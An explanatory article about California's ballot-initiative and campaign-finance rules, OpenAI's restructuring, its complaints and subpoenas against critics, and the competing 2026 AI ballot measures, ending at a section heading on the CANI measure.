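# OpenAI's 2026 complaint against two California ballot measures to regulate AI companies

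## How California initiatives and campaign finance complaints work

In February 2026 OpenAI asked California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), the state agency that enforces campaign finance, lobbying and ethics rules, to investigate Alexander Oldham, a private citizen, and his connections in the technology industry. The previous December, Oldham had filed two initiatives, which are proposed state laws that citizens put before the voters by collecting signatures. Both would have placed large AI companies under new state commissions. By the end of February he had withdrawn both, "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), which drew on an interview he gave to Politico. OpenAI had filed a complaint with a regulator, not a lawsuit, although some headlines said it had sued.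 The FPPC decides what to do with a complaint; no judge hears the matter at that stage, and the complainant cannot win damages.

Oldham's AI Safety Commission measure (state file number 25-0034) applied to large AI developers of any corporate form, while the Public Benefit measure (25-0033) applied only to nonprofits and public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose legal purpose includes a stated public benefit. It can pay dividends to shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interest against the stated benefit. OpenAI's operating company and its rival Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. In California's Corporations Code, however, "public benefit corporation" means a kind of nonprofit, and the for-profit form is called a "benefit corporation".

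### From filing to ballot

California adopted the initiative in 1911 as a result of a progressive revolt against railroad control of the Legislature, according to the Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?*. The person who formally files an initiative is its proponent. Under the California Secretary of State's *2017 Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017), a proponent may write the text without a lawyer, or may ask the Legislature's drafting office for help if 25 voters sign the request. The proponent then sends the text to the Attorney General with a $2,000 fee and declares, under penalty of perjury, that he or she is an adult citizen living in California. The state refunds the fee if the measure qualifies for the ballot within two years.

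The Attorney General's office posts the text online for 30 days of public comment and passes the comments to the proponent, who may amend the measure during that period and for five days after it. Amendments must be "reasonably germane" to the original subject, so a proponent cannot file a placeholder and later replace it with a law on an unrelated subject. Oldham seems to have used this window once, because the California Secretary of State's notice lists the AI Safety Commission measure as 25-0034A1, and the "A1" suffix marks an amended text.

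Meanwhile, the Department of Finance and the Legislative Analyst, who advises the Legislature on the budget, have 50 days from filing to estimate jointly what the measure would cost or bring in. The Attorney General then has 15 days to deliver a title and summary. The proponent must print these on every page that voters sign, and many signers will read nothing else. Oldham filed on 1 December 2025. He could start collecting signatures for the Public Benefit measure 65 days later, on 4 February 2026, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). The AI Safety Commission measure followed a day later, according to the timeline in Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

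From that point, a proponent has 180 days to gather signatures. Both of Oldham's initiatives proposed ordinary statutes, which need valid signatures from 546,651 registered voters, or 5 percent of the votes cast for governor in November 2022. A constitutional amendment needs 8 percent, or 874,641. Once the proponent has a quarter of the required signatures, they must notify the Secretary of State. The Legislature then holds hearings on the measure but cannot amend it or keep it off the ballot.

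For the Public Benefit measure, the 180 days ran to 3 August 2026, but using all of them would have meant missing that year's election. The Secretary of State certifies measures on the 131st day before a general election, which was 25 June in 2026, and county officials need time to check signatures before then. According to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*, the state advised campaigns to submit their petitions by 12 January if they expected a full count of signatures, or by 17 April if they expected a random sample check. Neither of Oldham's measures had a title by the January date, and the April date left him about ten weeks to collect signatures. A slower drive could still have aimed for a later ballot. Ballotpedia's *Over the past two weeks, 21 new ballot measures were certified* (2026) describes another initiative that would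 go to voters in 2028 unless the counties finished early, because its verification deadline fell after the cutoff.

Campaigns collect far more signatures than the law requires because county officials first check a random sample and project the number of valid signatures from it. If the projection is below 95 percent of the requirement, the measure fails. If it is between 95 and 110 percent, officials must check every signature, which may take 60 working days, according to Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California*. To qualify from the sample alone, a statute needs a projection of at least 601,317 valid signatures, according to Lassen News' *Secretary of State announces new measure eligible for November 2026 General Election* (2026).

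A measure with enough valid signatures is "eligible", and it becomes "qualified" on the 131st day before the election unless its proponent withdraws it first. The California Secretary of State (2026) announced that nine initiatives had qualified for the November 2026 ballot. Voters then approve or reject the proponent's text as written, by simple majority. If two conflicting measures pass, the one with more yes votes prevails. The Legislature generally cannot change a voter-approved statute unless the statute allows it.

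### The right to withdraw

*Elections Code section 9604*, as published by Public.Law, lets the proponents of a California initiative withdraw it at any time before it qualifies for the ballot. Before the petition goes to election officials, every proponent must sign the notice of withdrawal. After that, a majority is enough, until 5 p.m. on the day of certification. The notice takes effect when the Secretary of State receives it. People who have already signed the petition cannot prevent a withdrawal, though the petition form must warn them that it can happen. Because Oldham was the only proponent of both measures, he could withdraw them alone, and anyone who wanted to continue with the same text would have had to file it again.

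The section was written with bargaining in mind. Its opening lines describe negotiations between competing interests that might lead to a bill in the Legislature, and withdrawal "as a result". But the California Secretary of State reads it as a general permission to withdraw at any time before certification. A 2014 law lets proponents withdraw a measure even after officials have verified its signatures, and they had done so 14 times by December 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *List of California ballot initiatives that were withdrawn after signature verification*. In June 2026 Uber and the Consumer Attorneys of California, each of which had backed an initiative against the other, announced a deal to withdraw both. Oldham, who gave up within weeks of clearance, lacked the leverage of a proponent with half a million signatures.

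### What a signature drive costs

Qualifying an initiative for the ballot costs much more than filing it. The Hoover Institution notes that volunteers almost never collect enough signatures in 180 days, so campaigns pay firms that charge by the signature and raise their rates as deadlines approach. Ballotpedia's *California ballot initiative petition signature costs* divides what a campaign spent on its petition drive by the number of signatures the law required, rather than the number collected, because counties do not routinely publish how many signatures a campaign submitted. For the five 2024 measures in its table, the cost averaged $15.08 per required signature and ranged from $13.59 to $18.19.

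At the average, one of Oldham's measures would have cost

546,651 × $15.08 ≈ $8.24 million,

and at the two extremes roughly $7.4 million or $9.9 million. Prices move a lot between elections: the average was $7.22 in 2020 and $16.18 in 2022. Two measures need two sets of signatures, so the pair might have come to $16 million or more, less whatever a campaign could save by having the same people carry both petitions. The filing fees for the two were $4,000.

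A proponent needs only a text and $2,000 to get a measure onto the state's website, where it looks just like the first step in a funded campaign. Most filings fail. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*, counted 2,152 initiatives submitted for a title and summary since the process began. Of these, 19 percent collected enough signatures. Voters approved 35 percent of the 401 that appeared on the ballot, or about 140 new laws, one for every fifteen filings.

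### The regulator and the rules on political money

The FPPC oversees the money spent on such drives. Voters created the agency in 1974 by passing Proposition 9, an initiative that also enacted the Political Reform Act. The agency enforces this law, which covers campaign finance, lobbying and conflicts of interest. The *2025 Fair Political Practices Commission Annual Report* (2025) describes a nonpartisan body of five commissioners. An Enforcement Division of lawyers, investigators and auditors works under them and handles the cases.

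The Act sets separate reporting rules for lobbying and campaigning. Lobbying means trying to influence legislators or state agencies, as when a company pays someone to talk to senators about an AI bill or to officials about a regulation. Above certain amounts, both the company and the lobbyist must register or report. Campaigning means trying to influence voters, as when someone pays for signatures or advertisements in support of an initiative. This counts as campaigning even if the initiative would do the same thing as a bill, because voters are the lawmakers in an initiative. One organisation can do both in the same year and owe both kinds of report. The distinction can also be unclear when a proponent uses a pending initiative to bargain with the Legislature.

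On the campaign side, duties begin when a person or group becomes a campaign committee. Section 82013 of the Government Code has three triggers, each counted over a calendar year:

- receiving contributions of $2,000 or more;
- making independent expenditures of $1,000 or more, meaning money spent on communications for or against a measure or candidate without coordinating with the campaign concerned;
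- giving $10,000 or more to candidates or committees.

Contributions include goods and services as well as cash, so a donor who pays a lawyer or a polling firm on a campaign's behalf has made a contribution. Ideas, family ties, shared opinions and volunteers' unpaid time do not count, so a complaint about hidden backers needs evidence that somebody paid for something.

A committee that passes the threshold has ten days to register with the Secretary of State. It must then file periodic statements of what it has raised and spent, and name each donor who has given $100 or more. Some payments must be reported sooner. Under the FPPC's filing schedule for ballot measure committees in the June 2026 election, for instance, a committee that makes independent expenditures of $1,000 or more on another measure or candidate in the last 90 days before that vote must report them within 24 hours. A committee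 that pays people to circulate a petition must also show signers a list of its top funders, under a rule the California Secretary of State applies to initiatives titled since 2020. Giving money through someone else to hide its source is a separate violation, which the FPPC calls campaign money laundering.

According to its *File a Complaint* page, the FPPC does not handle complaints about false or misleading campaign materials, election fraud or Elections Code violations. The page directs people with these complaints to prosecutors or other agencies.

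### What happens to a complaint

Anyone may complain, anonymously or by name. A sworn complaint, which the complainant makes under penalty of perjury, carries extra rights. It must identify the provision that someone has allegedly broken, describe the facts as exactly as possible and include the evidence or say where investigators could find it. (The FPPC also asks people not to rely solely on AI, having recently rejected several complaints that rested on incorrect AI analysis.)

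The FPPC's *§ 18360. Complaints Filed with the Commission* sets the timetable for handling a complaint. Within three business days, the Enforcement Division sends the accused person a copy and an invitation to respond, unless it rejects the complaint at once or fears that notice would jeopardise the investigation. Within 14 calendar days, it must tell the complainant whether it intends to open a case, refer the matter elsewhere, take no action, take more time, or do something else the enforcement chief thinks fit. A dissatisfied complainant has 20 days to ask the agency's executive director to reconsider, and the director has another 20 to answer. New allegations at that stage count as a new complaint.

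The statute behind this regulation is stricter if read literally. Public.Law's copy of *Government Code section 83115* says the commission "shall investigate possible violations" upon anyone's sworn complaint. The regulation lets staff decline, and the statute allows for that by requiring the commission to give reasons for "nonaction". Neither text sets a deadline for finishing an investigation, and the regulation doesn't require the commission to drop a case because the proponent has withdrawn the measure.

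The FPPC's early notice to the accused, which includes the complaint, shows only that someone swore to an allegation and that staff did not reject it within three days. The FPPC may release the complaint to the public two days after emailing the notice, but its staff may not comment on the facts of a pending matter. An accusation can therefore circulate for months before any official has evaluated it, and someone without a lawyer or a press office is poorly equipped to answer it.

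The FPPC can close a case with a letter finding no violation, an advisory letter or a warning letter, or it can prosecute and seek a fine. Under section 83116 of the Government Code, fines can be up to $5,000 per violation and go to the state. People with little experience who commit minor violations can take a course instead, and 266 did so in 2025. That year the FPPC resolved 1,268 cases, 93 of them by settlement and three by default, and imposed $543,539 in fines, or about $430 per case resolved. The Act also allows civil suits and criminal prosecution, but most cases go through the agency's own administrative process, according to the California Globe.

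The agency closes some cases without a finding either way. In one case, a sworn complaint accused a man of pay-to-play violations. Evans (2026), in *No Action Closure Letter re FPPC No. 2025-00766; John Maceri*, told his lawyer that the agency was closing the case because there was "insufficient evidence to support a finding" against him. Evans gave a two-sentence explanation and did not say that the man had followed the law. The case number dates from 2025 and the letter from 8 May 2026, so the case was open for at least four months.

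## OpenAI's restructuring and its first complaint to the regulator in 2025

OpenAI first complained to the FPPC in July 2025, when it accused the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), a group with undisclosed donors, of breaking California's lobbying rules. CANI had sponsored a bill that could have stopped OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company, and OpenAI suspected that Elon Musk was behind the group. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now competes with it, was already suing to block the restructuring.

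### The plan to end nonprofit control

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans, benefits all of humanity. Altman proposed a structure in which the technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" while the staff earn startup-like pay, in a 2015 message quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. Musk put in $38 million in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) alleged that he had pledged $1 billion, and that he quit after the other founders refused to give him control or let his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI. He later founded a rival AI company, xAI.

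In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit controlled it, and a cap limited what investors could earn. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, who soon returned. Investors reportedly balked at leaving such a board in charge, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control.

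A charity cannot simply hand its assets to shareholders, so the plan needed the approval of two state attorneys general, as Fortune explained. Rob Bonta supervises charitable assets in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Kathleen Jennings represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in Delaware, including OpenAI. Given OpenAI's mission, its beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024.

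Two of the objectors, Musk and Meta, were competitors. Musk had sued OpenAI, and Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI, urged Bonta to stop the conversion. Meta argued that other startups could copy it and enjoy a nonprofit's tax status until they began to make money, The Markup (2025) reported. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been writing to both attorneys general since Altman's firing. It argued instead that OpenAI did not operate like a nonprofit, so it should lose that status and run openly as a business.

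Many other objectors had no commercial stake. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 9 April, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations accused OpenAI of letting its charitable assets go to private profit. According to Fortune, their main concern was that the nonprofit should receive fair market value for whatever it gave up. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) reported that more than 30 former OpenAI employees, along with Nobel laureates and civil society figures, asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring altogether. A large enough shareholding for the nonprofit could satisfy the people worried about price, but not those who thought a charity, rather than investors, should control the development of AGI.

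On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Board chair Bret Taylor attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, and ordinary stock would replace the capped profits. Altman told employees that making OpenAI's services broadly available would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually perhaps trillions. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it seemed one AGI effort might dominate. Ten days later, in a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) answered the April petition, which it said contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and the law.

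### What the nonprofit received and what it controls

The attorneys general took until the autumn to finish. Bonta's office and OpenAI recorded their agreement in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

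According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the Foundation gets more shares the higher the price is above that mark. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI.

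The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26 percent stake. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in its charter, to sell itself or its material assets, or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares.

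On questions of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interest. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

Bonta obtained the right to 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission, a weakening of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. This right does not let him veto those changes, but he reserved all his existing legal powers, and disputes under the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he counted OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had won.

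Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers against the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described the nonprofit as "nominally" in control. At the closing, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. To help address this overlap, the California agreement required annual training for the shared directors on their duties to each body, and the addition of a second Foundation-only director within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, filled that seat in September 2026, bringing the number of Foundation-only directors to two out of eleven, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website. The Chronicle of Philanthropy pointed out that, despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a foundation, so it need not pay out a minimum share of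 its assets each year.

On paper, the nonprofit ended up with much more than the 2024 plan would have left it, but a majority of its board had reasons to favour the company it was supposed to oversee. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, argued in *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* that evidence from Musk's trial justified reopening the agreement. The agreements also could not stop voters from changing the law, and a ballot initiative backed by CANI could have reversed conversions from nonprofit to for-profit.

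### CANI and its bill

Before turning to the ballot, CANI sponsored Assembly Bill 501, authored by Democratic Assemblymember Diane Papan. (In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that promotes it.) The bill did not mention OpenAI, but it covered what it called startup venture capital nonprofits with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) reported that the bill would have barred them from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total and from becoming business corporations or public benefit corporations.

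Papan filed that text on 24 March 2025. On 3 April, without an announcement, she replaced all of it with provisions on aircraft liens, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI's For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). Politico puts the bill's introduction in February and its rewriting in March. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, expressed astonishment in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit*. He had signed a petition for the original version a few days earlier, as had the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun. In KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, Papan's district director said the policy was complex and needed more time and resources. The bill kept its number, and in August 2026 the Assembly voted 78 to 0 for the final version, which LegiScan's *CA AB501* lists under "Lawsuits,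 liens, and other encumbrances".

CANI was so new that it had not yet had to file tax documents about its funding. State filings listed a lawyer at a prominent firm as its agent, and its president was Jeffrey Mark Gardner. In the spring of 2025 Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI and former chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote to the group asking for a meeting and for the sources of its money. She accused Musk of a "coordinated campaign" against OpenAI and asked whether CANI was affiliated with him, saying that several of its public positions "echo themes and language" in his efforts.

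CANI's spokesperson, Becky Warren, denied that Musk funded it and accused OpenAI of trying to create a distraction. She called CANI a grassroots organisation and named two funders: Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who died in 2024. Politico found no other definite sign of a link to Musk.

The group's use of the same argument as Musk is poor evidence that he funded it. The claim that OpenAI was abandoning its charitable purpose was the obvious objection to the plan, and former employees and dozens of nonprofits had made it too. But Warren's answer was incomplete. It ruled out one donor and named two without giving amounts, and a group that hires a spokesperson and sponsors a bill probably has money as well as volunteers. OpenAI could fairly ask who was paying, but it had much less reason to assume that it was Musk.

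### The complaint of July 2025

OpenAI complained to the FPPC three months after the bill died, apparently on Monday 7 July 2025. According to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025), O'Leary wrote in the complaint that CANI had "committed multiple violations of the Political Reform Act" and asked the agency to act immediately. BlockBeats' *OpenAI is accused of having ties to Musk and violating lobbying rules*, summarising a Politico report, described two main accusations, that CANI had failed to report payments for lobbying on AB 501 and that the person it named as responsible might not exist. The complaint also raised the suspected tie to Musk again.

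Of these, the missing lobbying reports were the most natural subject for the FPPC. Under the FPPC's broad reading of the duty to report, an organisation that qualifies as a lobbyist employer must report every payment meant to influence legislation, including pay for people who are not lobbyists, unless an exception applies. To prove a violation, someone would have to show that CANI spent enough on AB 501 to owe a report. CANI sponsored the bill, so it probably spent some money on it, but the sponsorship does not show how much. A lawyer's fee for incorporating the group, for example, would not count as a payment to influence the bill.

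The second accusation was apparently that Gardner, CANI's president, was a front for someone else, and OpenAI suspected Musk. As part of its case, OpenAI cited the fact that CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, whose name it took as a possible connection to Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* recounts that the owners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street's former name, Tesla Street, and that Musk knew nothing about it. Their explanation means the name is not evidence of a link. OpenAI's decision to raise it also suggests that the company was having difficulty connecting CANI to Musk.

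O'Leary defended the inquiry by saying that CANI and other critics continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", and that the public should know if their backers owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors. The groups denied any ties to Musk or Meta. Her argument has some force, because Musk and Meta had openly opposed the restructuring and stood to gain if it failed. However, the Political Reform Act requires reports of certain payments but does not forbid rivals from paying for advocacy, so OpenAI had to show that CANI was required to file a report.

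That autumn the FPPC dismissed the complaint for insufficient evidence. Such rejections were common. In October 2025 alone, the FPPC's Enforcement Division rejected 88 complaints and referrals while opening 94 cases. The dismissal did not clear CANI or resolve the question of its donors. Allegations of hidden money are hard to prove because the accused holds the relevant bank records and contracts, and the agency is unlikely to demand them without some initial evidence.

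O'Leary, a governor's former chief of staff who represented OpenAI, met FPPC staff after the dismissal. Few people who complain to the agency have a representative with that background, but the meeting is not evidence of improper influence. OpenAI made further allegations about CANI in its February 2026 complaint.

### Subpoenas to critics

Meanwhile OpenAI was using subpoenas in Musk's lawsuit to seek much of the same information. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. In a federal civil case, either side's lawyers can send one to an outsider without a judge's prior approval. The recipient may object, and a judge usually becomes involved only if the sender and recipient cannot settle the objection. OpenAI had tried to subpoena CANI before complaining to the FPPC. By mid-October 2025 at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company had received subpoenas, according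 to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

The recipients included the San Francisco Foundation, which had led the April petition to Bonta, and Encode, an AI policy nonprofit. In early August OpenAI served two subpoenas, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). Calvin later wrote that a sheriff's deputy had knocked on his door as he and his wife sat down to dinner. On 19 August a man brought legal documents to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Johnston's roommate messaged him about the visit, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). The Midas Project had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's evolution.

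The demands covered information about donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News. OpenAI also asked Calvin for his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies, according to his statement, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. It asked the Midas Project for its communications with journalists and others, according to The Decoder.

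Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine part of gathering evidence. He said OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin, and that sheriffs often deliver such papers. He argued that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, so OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Encode had ties to him or to other competitors. He said several critics had become active only after Musk challenged the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know whether they had coordinated with him and who had paid for their campaigns. On SB 53, Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how it should fit with other standards.

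His explanation is most convincing for Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case, and for requests about Musk himself. Encode denied any contact with Musk. The other six groups had taken no part in the lawsuit. The request about SB 53 is harder to defend, because that bill regulated safety practices at large AI companies and did not decide whether OpenAI could restructure. Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". Some OpenAI employees also questioned the tactic publicly.

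Answering OpenAI's subpoenas was expensive for small organisations, whatever the documents contained. Johnston complained that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena, although his group had criticised Musk's xAI more harshly than OpenAI. Meta, which had far greater resources, objected in court when OpenAI sought its records on Musk's attempt to take over OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta argued it had not joined the bid and that OpenAI should ask those who had.

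OpenAI accused Musk again in April 2026, when Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior" in his efforts to block the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). On 18 May a federal court in Oakland dismissed Musk's claims after a jury found that he had sued too late, AP reported. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether Musk had any part in the nonprofits' campaigns.

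## The AI initiatives filed for the November 2026 ballot

Proponents filed five AI initiatives in California between October and December 2025, the month CANI turned to the ballot. Ballotpedia noted that the state's voters could become the first in the country to decide on such measures. *OpenAI backs child safety group’s AI ballot fight* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had built a team for California ballot measures in the summer of 2025 because it expected resistance to its restructuring.

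| Filed | Measure | Proponent | Backer | What it would do | Status on 22 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | California Kids AI Safety Act (25-0025) | James Steyer | Common Sense Media | Keep minors off certain chatbots, ban smartphones during the school day and set damages for harm | Cleared for signatures on 26 December; dropped on 9 January |
| 1 December 2025 | CANI measure (25-0032) | Poornima Ramarao | CANI | Put research charities that become businesses, and the resulting companies, under a state board | Cleared on 4 February |
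| 1 December 2025 | Public Benefit measure (25-0033) | Alexander Oldham | None disclosed | Require AI developers with a public mission to get a state commission's approval for their public benefit plans | Cleared on 4 February |
| 1 December 2025 | AI Safety Commission measure (25-0034) | Alexander Oldham | None disclosed | Create a commission to license large AI developers and review capability expansions | Cleared on 5 February |
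| 5 December 2025 | AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act (25-0036), amended into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act | Thomas Hiltachk | OpenAI, joined in January by Common Sense Media | At first, restate existing chatbot law; later, require age checks, parental controls and safety audits | Cleared on 10 February; OpenAI had decided not to proceed |

### Two rival child-safety measures

The contest over child safety began when Governor Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064 in October 2025. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for children's safety online, had sponsored the bill. It would have made companies meet basic safety requirements before offering companion chatbots to minors, according to Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Companion chatbots are AI systems designed to keep up a personal relationship with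 a user over many conversations. OpenAI and the main industry groups lobbied against the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*. Newsom signed a milder bill, Senate Bill 243, by Senator Steve Padilla.

Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, filed his initiative nine days after his group announced the veto. The initiative would have required the state to sort AI products by risk and identify those "unacceptable" for children, according to Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*. The Legislative Analyst expected enforcement to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, with fees covering some or all of it.

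OpenAI responded by proposing the milder law as a ballot measure. The *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) largely reproduced SB 243. It would require chatbot operators to remind users they knew to be minors, at least every three hours, that they were talking to a machine. Operators would also need a protocol against content encouraging suicide and would have to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation could sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer, did not mention OpenAI in the filing, and the rules did not require him to. An OpenAI spokesperson later confirmed the company's involvement to the Sacramento Bee.

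SB 243 did not need an initiative to take effect, but an initiative would have given OpenAI two limits on later changes. The Legislature can amend an ordinary statute by majority vote, but it could have amended OpenAI's initiative only by a two-thirds vote and only in ways that furthered the measure's purposes. Steyer's text allowed changes by simple majority.

The other gain came from a clause about competing measures. If voters approved both OpenAI's initiative and another on "the same subject", the one with more yes votes would take effect and the other would be void in full. Hiltachk named Steyer's measure in the clause. If 58 percent of voters had approved OpenAI's measure and 55 percent Steyer's, Steyer's would have failed despite its majority, and nobody would have had to show that the two texts conflicted. Voters who wanted chatbots to be safer for children might well have voted for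 both.

Steyer's measure had a similar clause, but OpenAI had less at risk because its measure only copied an existing law, whereas Common Sense Media could lose every new protection it had proposed. Hiltachk said OpenAI's measure was a response to attempts by "opponents of AI" to block SB 243 before it took effect. Padilla, who wrote SB 243, called the initiative "cynically designed to hijack my legislation" and said it would make the law exceptionally hard to strengthen.

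### The merger and OpenAI's retreat

In December Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, suggested a compromise to Steyer. On 9 January 2026 they announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which they had filed the day before as an amendment to OpenAI's initiative. Its text shows the old chapter heading struck out and replaced. OpenAI had filed the original initiative on 5 December, so the window for amending it closed on about 9 January. A new initiative would not have been cleared until mid-March, about a month before the state's suggested date for handing in signatures.

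The joint measure went well beyond SB 243. Companies would have to estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to anyone who appeared to be under 18. Common Sense Media (2026) also listed parental controls, annual risk assessments, independent audits reported to the Attorney General, and a ban on advertising aimed at children. The measure would bar chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with minors or fostering emotional dependence.

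Steyer made substantial concessions in return. He dropped the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, CalMatters reported. He also gave up the right to sue, leaving enforcement to the Attorney General, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Both sides' earlier texts had given injured people some way to claim damages in court. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this change because it was then facing several lawsuits from families who blamed ChatGPT for suicides or delusions, though Lehane described the partnership as a way to build public trust. OpenAI planned to contribute at least $10 million, according to two people with knowledge of the deal.

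CalMatters and Padilla described the measure as a constitutional amendment, but the Legislative Analyst's Office treats it as a proposed statute, which needs fewer signatures, in *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026). The distinction affects the strength of Padilla's objection, which was that a constitutional provision would be very hard to revise. As a statute, the measure still required a two-thirds vote for changes, but the Legislature could make them without going back to the voters.

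In early February two technology policy groups, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, sent lawmakers a letter opposing the OpenAI-backed measure. They argued that it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and that its definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. CITED's director, John Bennett, objected that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI, without the advocates who had worked with him on earlier bills. Bennett also found the tactics puzzling, because campaigners usually file an overly strong initiative and use it to bargain with the Legislature. Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, but did not directly address the letter's points.

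Steyer had said from the start that he would prefer a bill, which would save the cost of a campaign. The state cleared the joint measure for signature gathering on 10 February, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. Two days later, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) and Encode, which OpenAI had subpoenaed the previous summer, welcomed OpenAI's decision "not to go through with the ill-conceived ballot initiative" and promised to fight any bill that copied the initiative. Three of the five initiatives remained, all aimed at OpenAI or at AI developers more broadly.

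### The CANI measure

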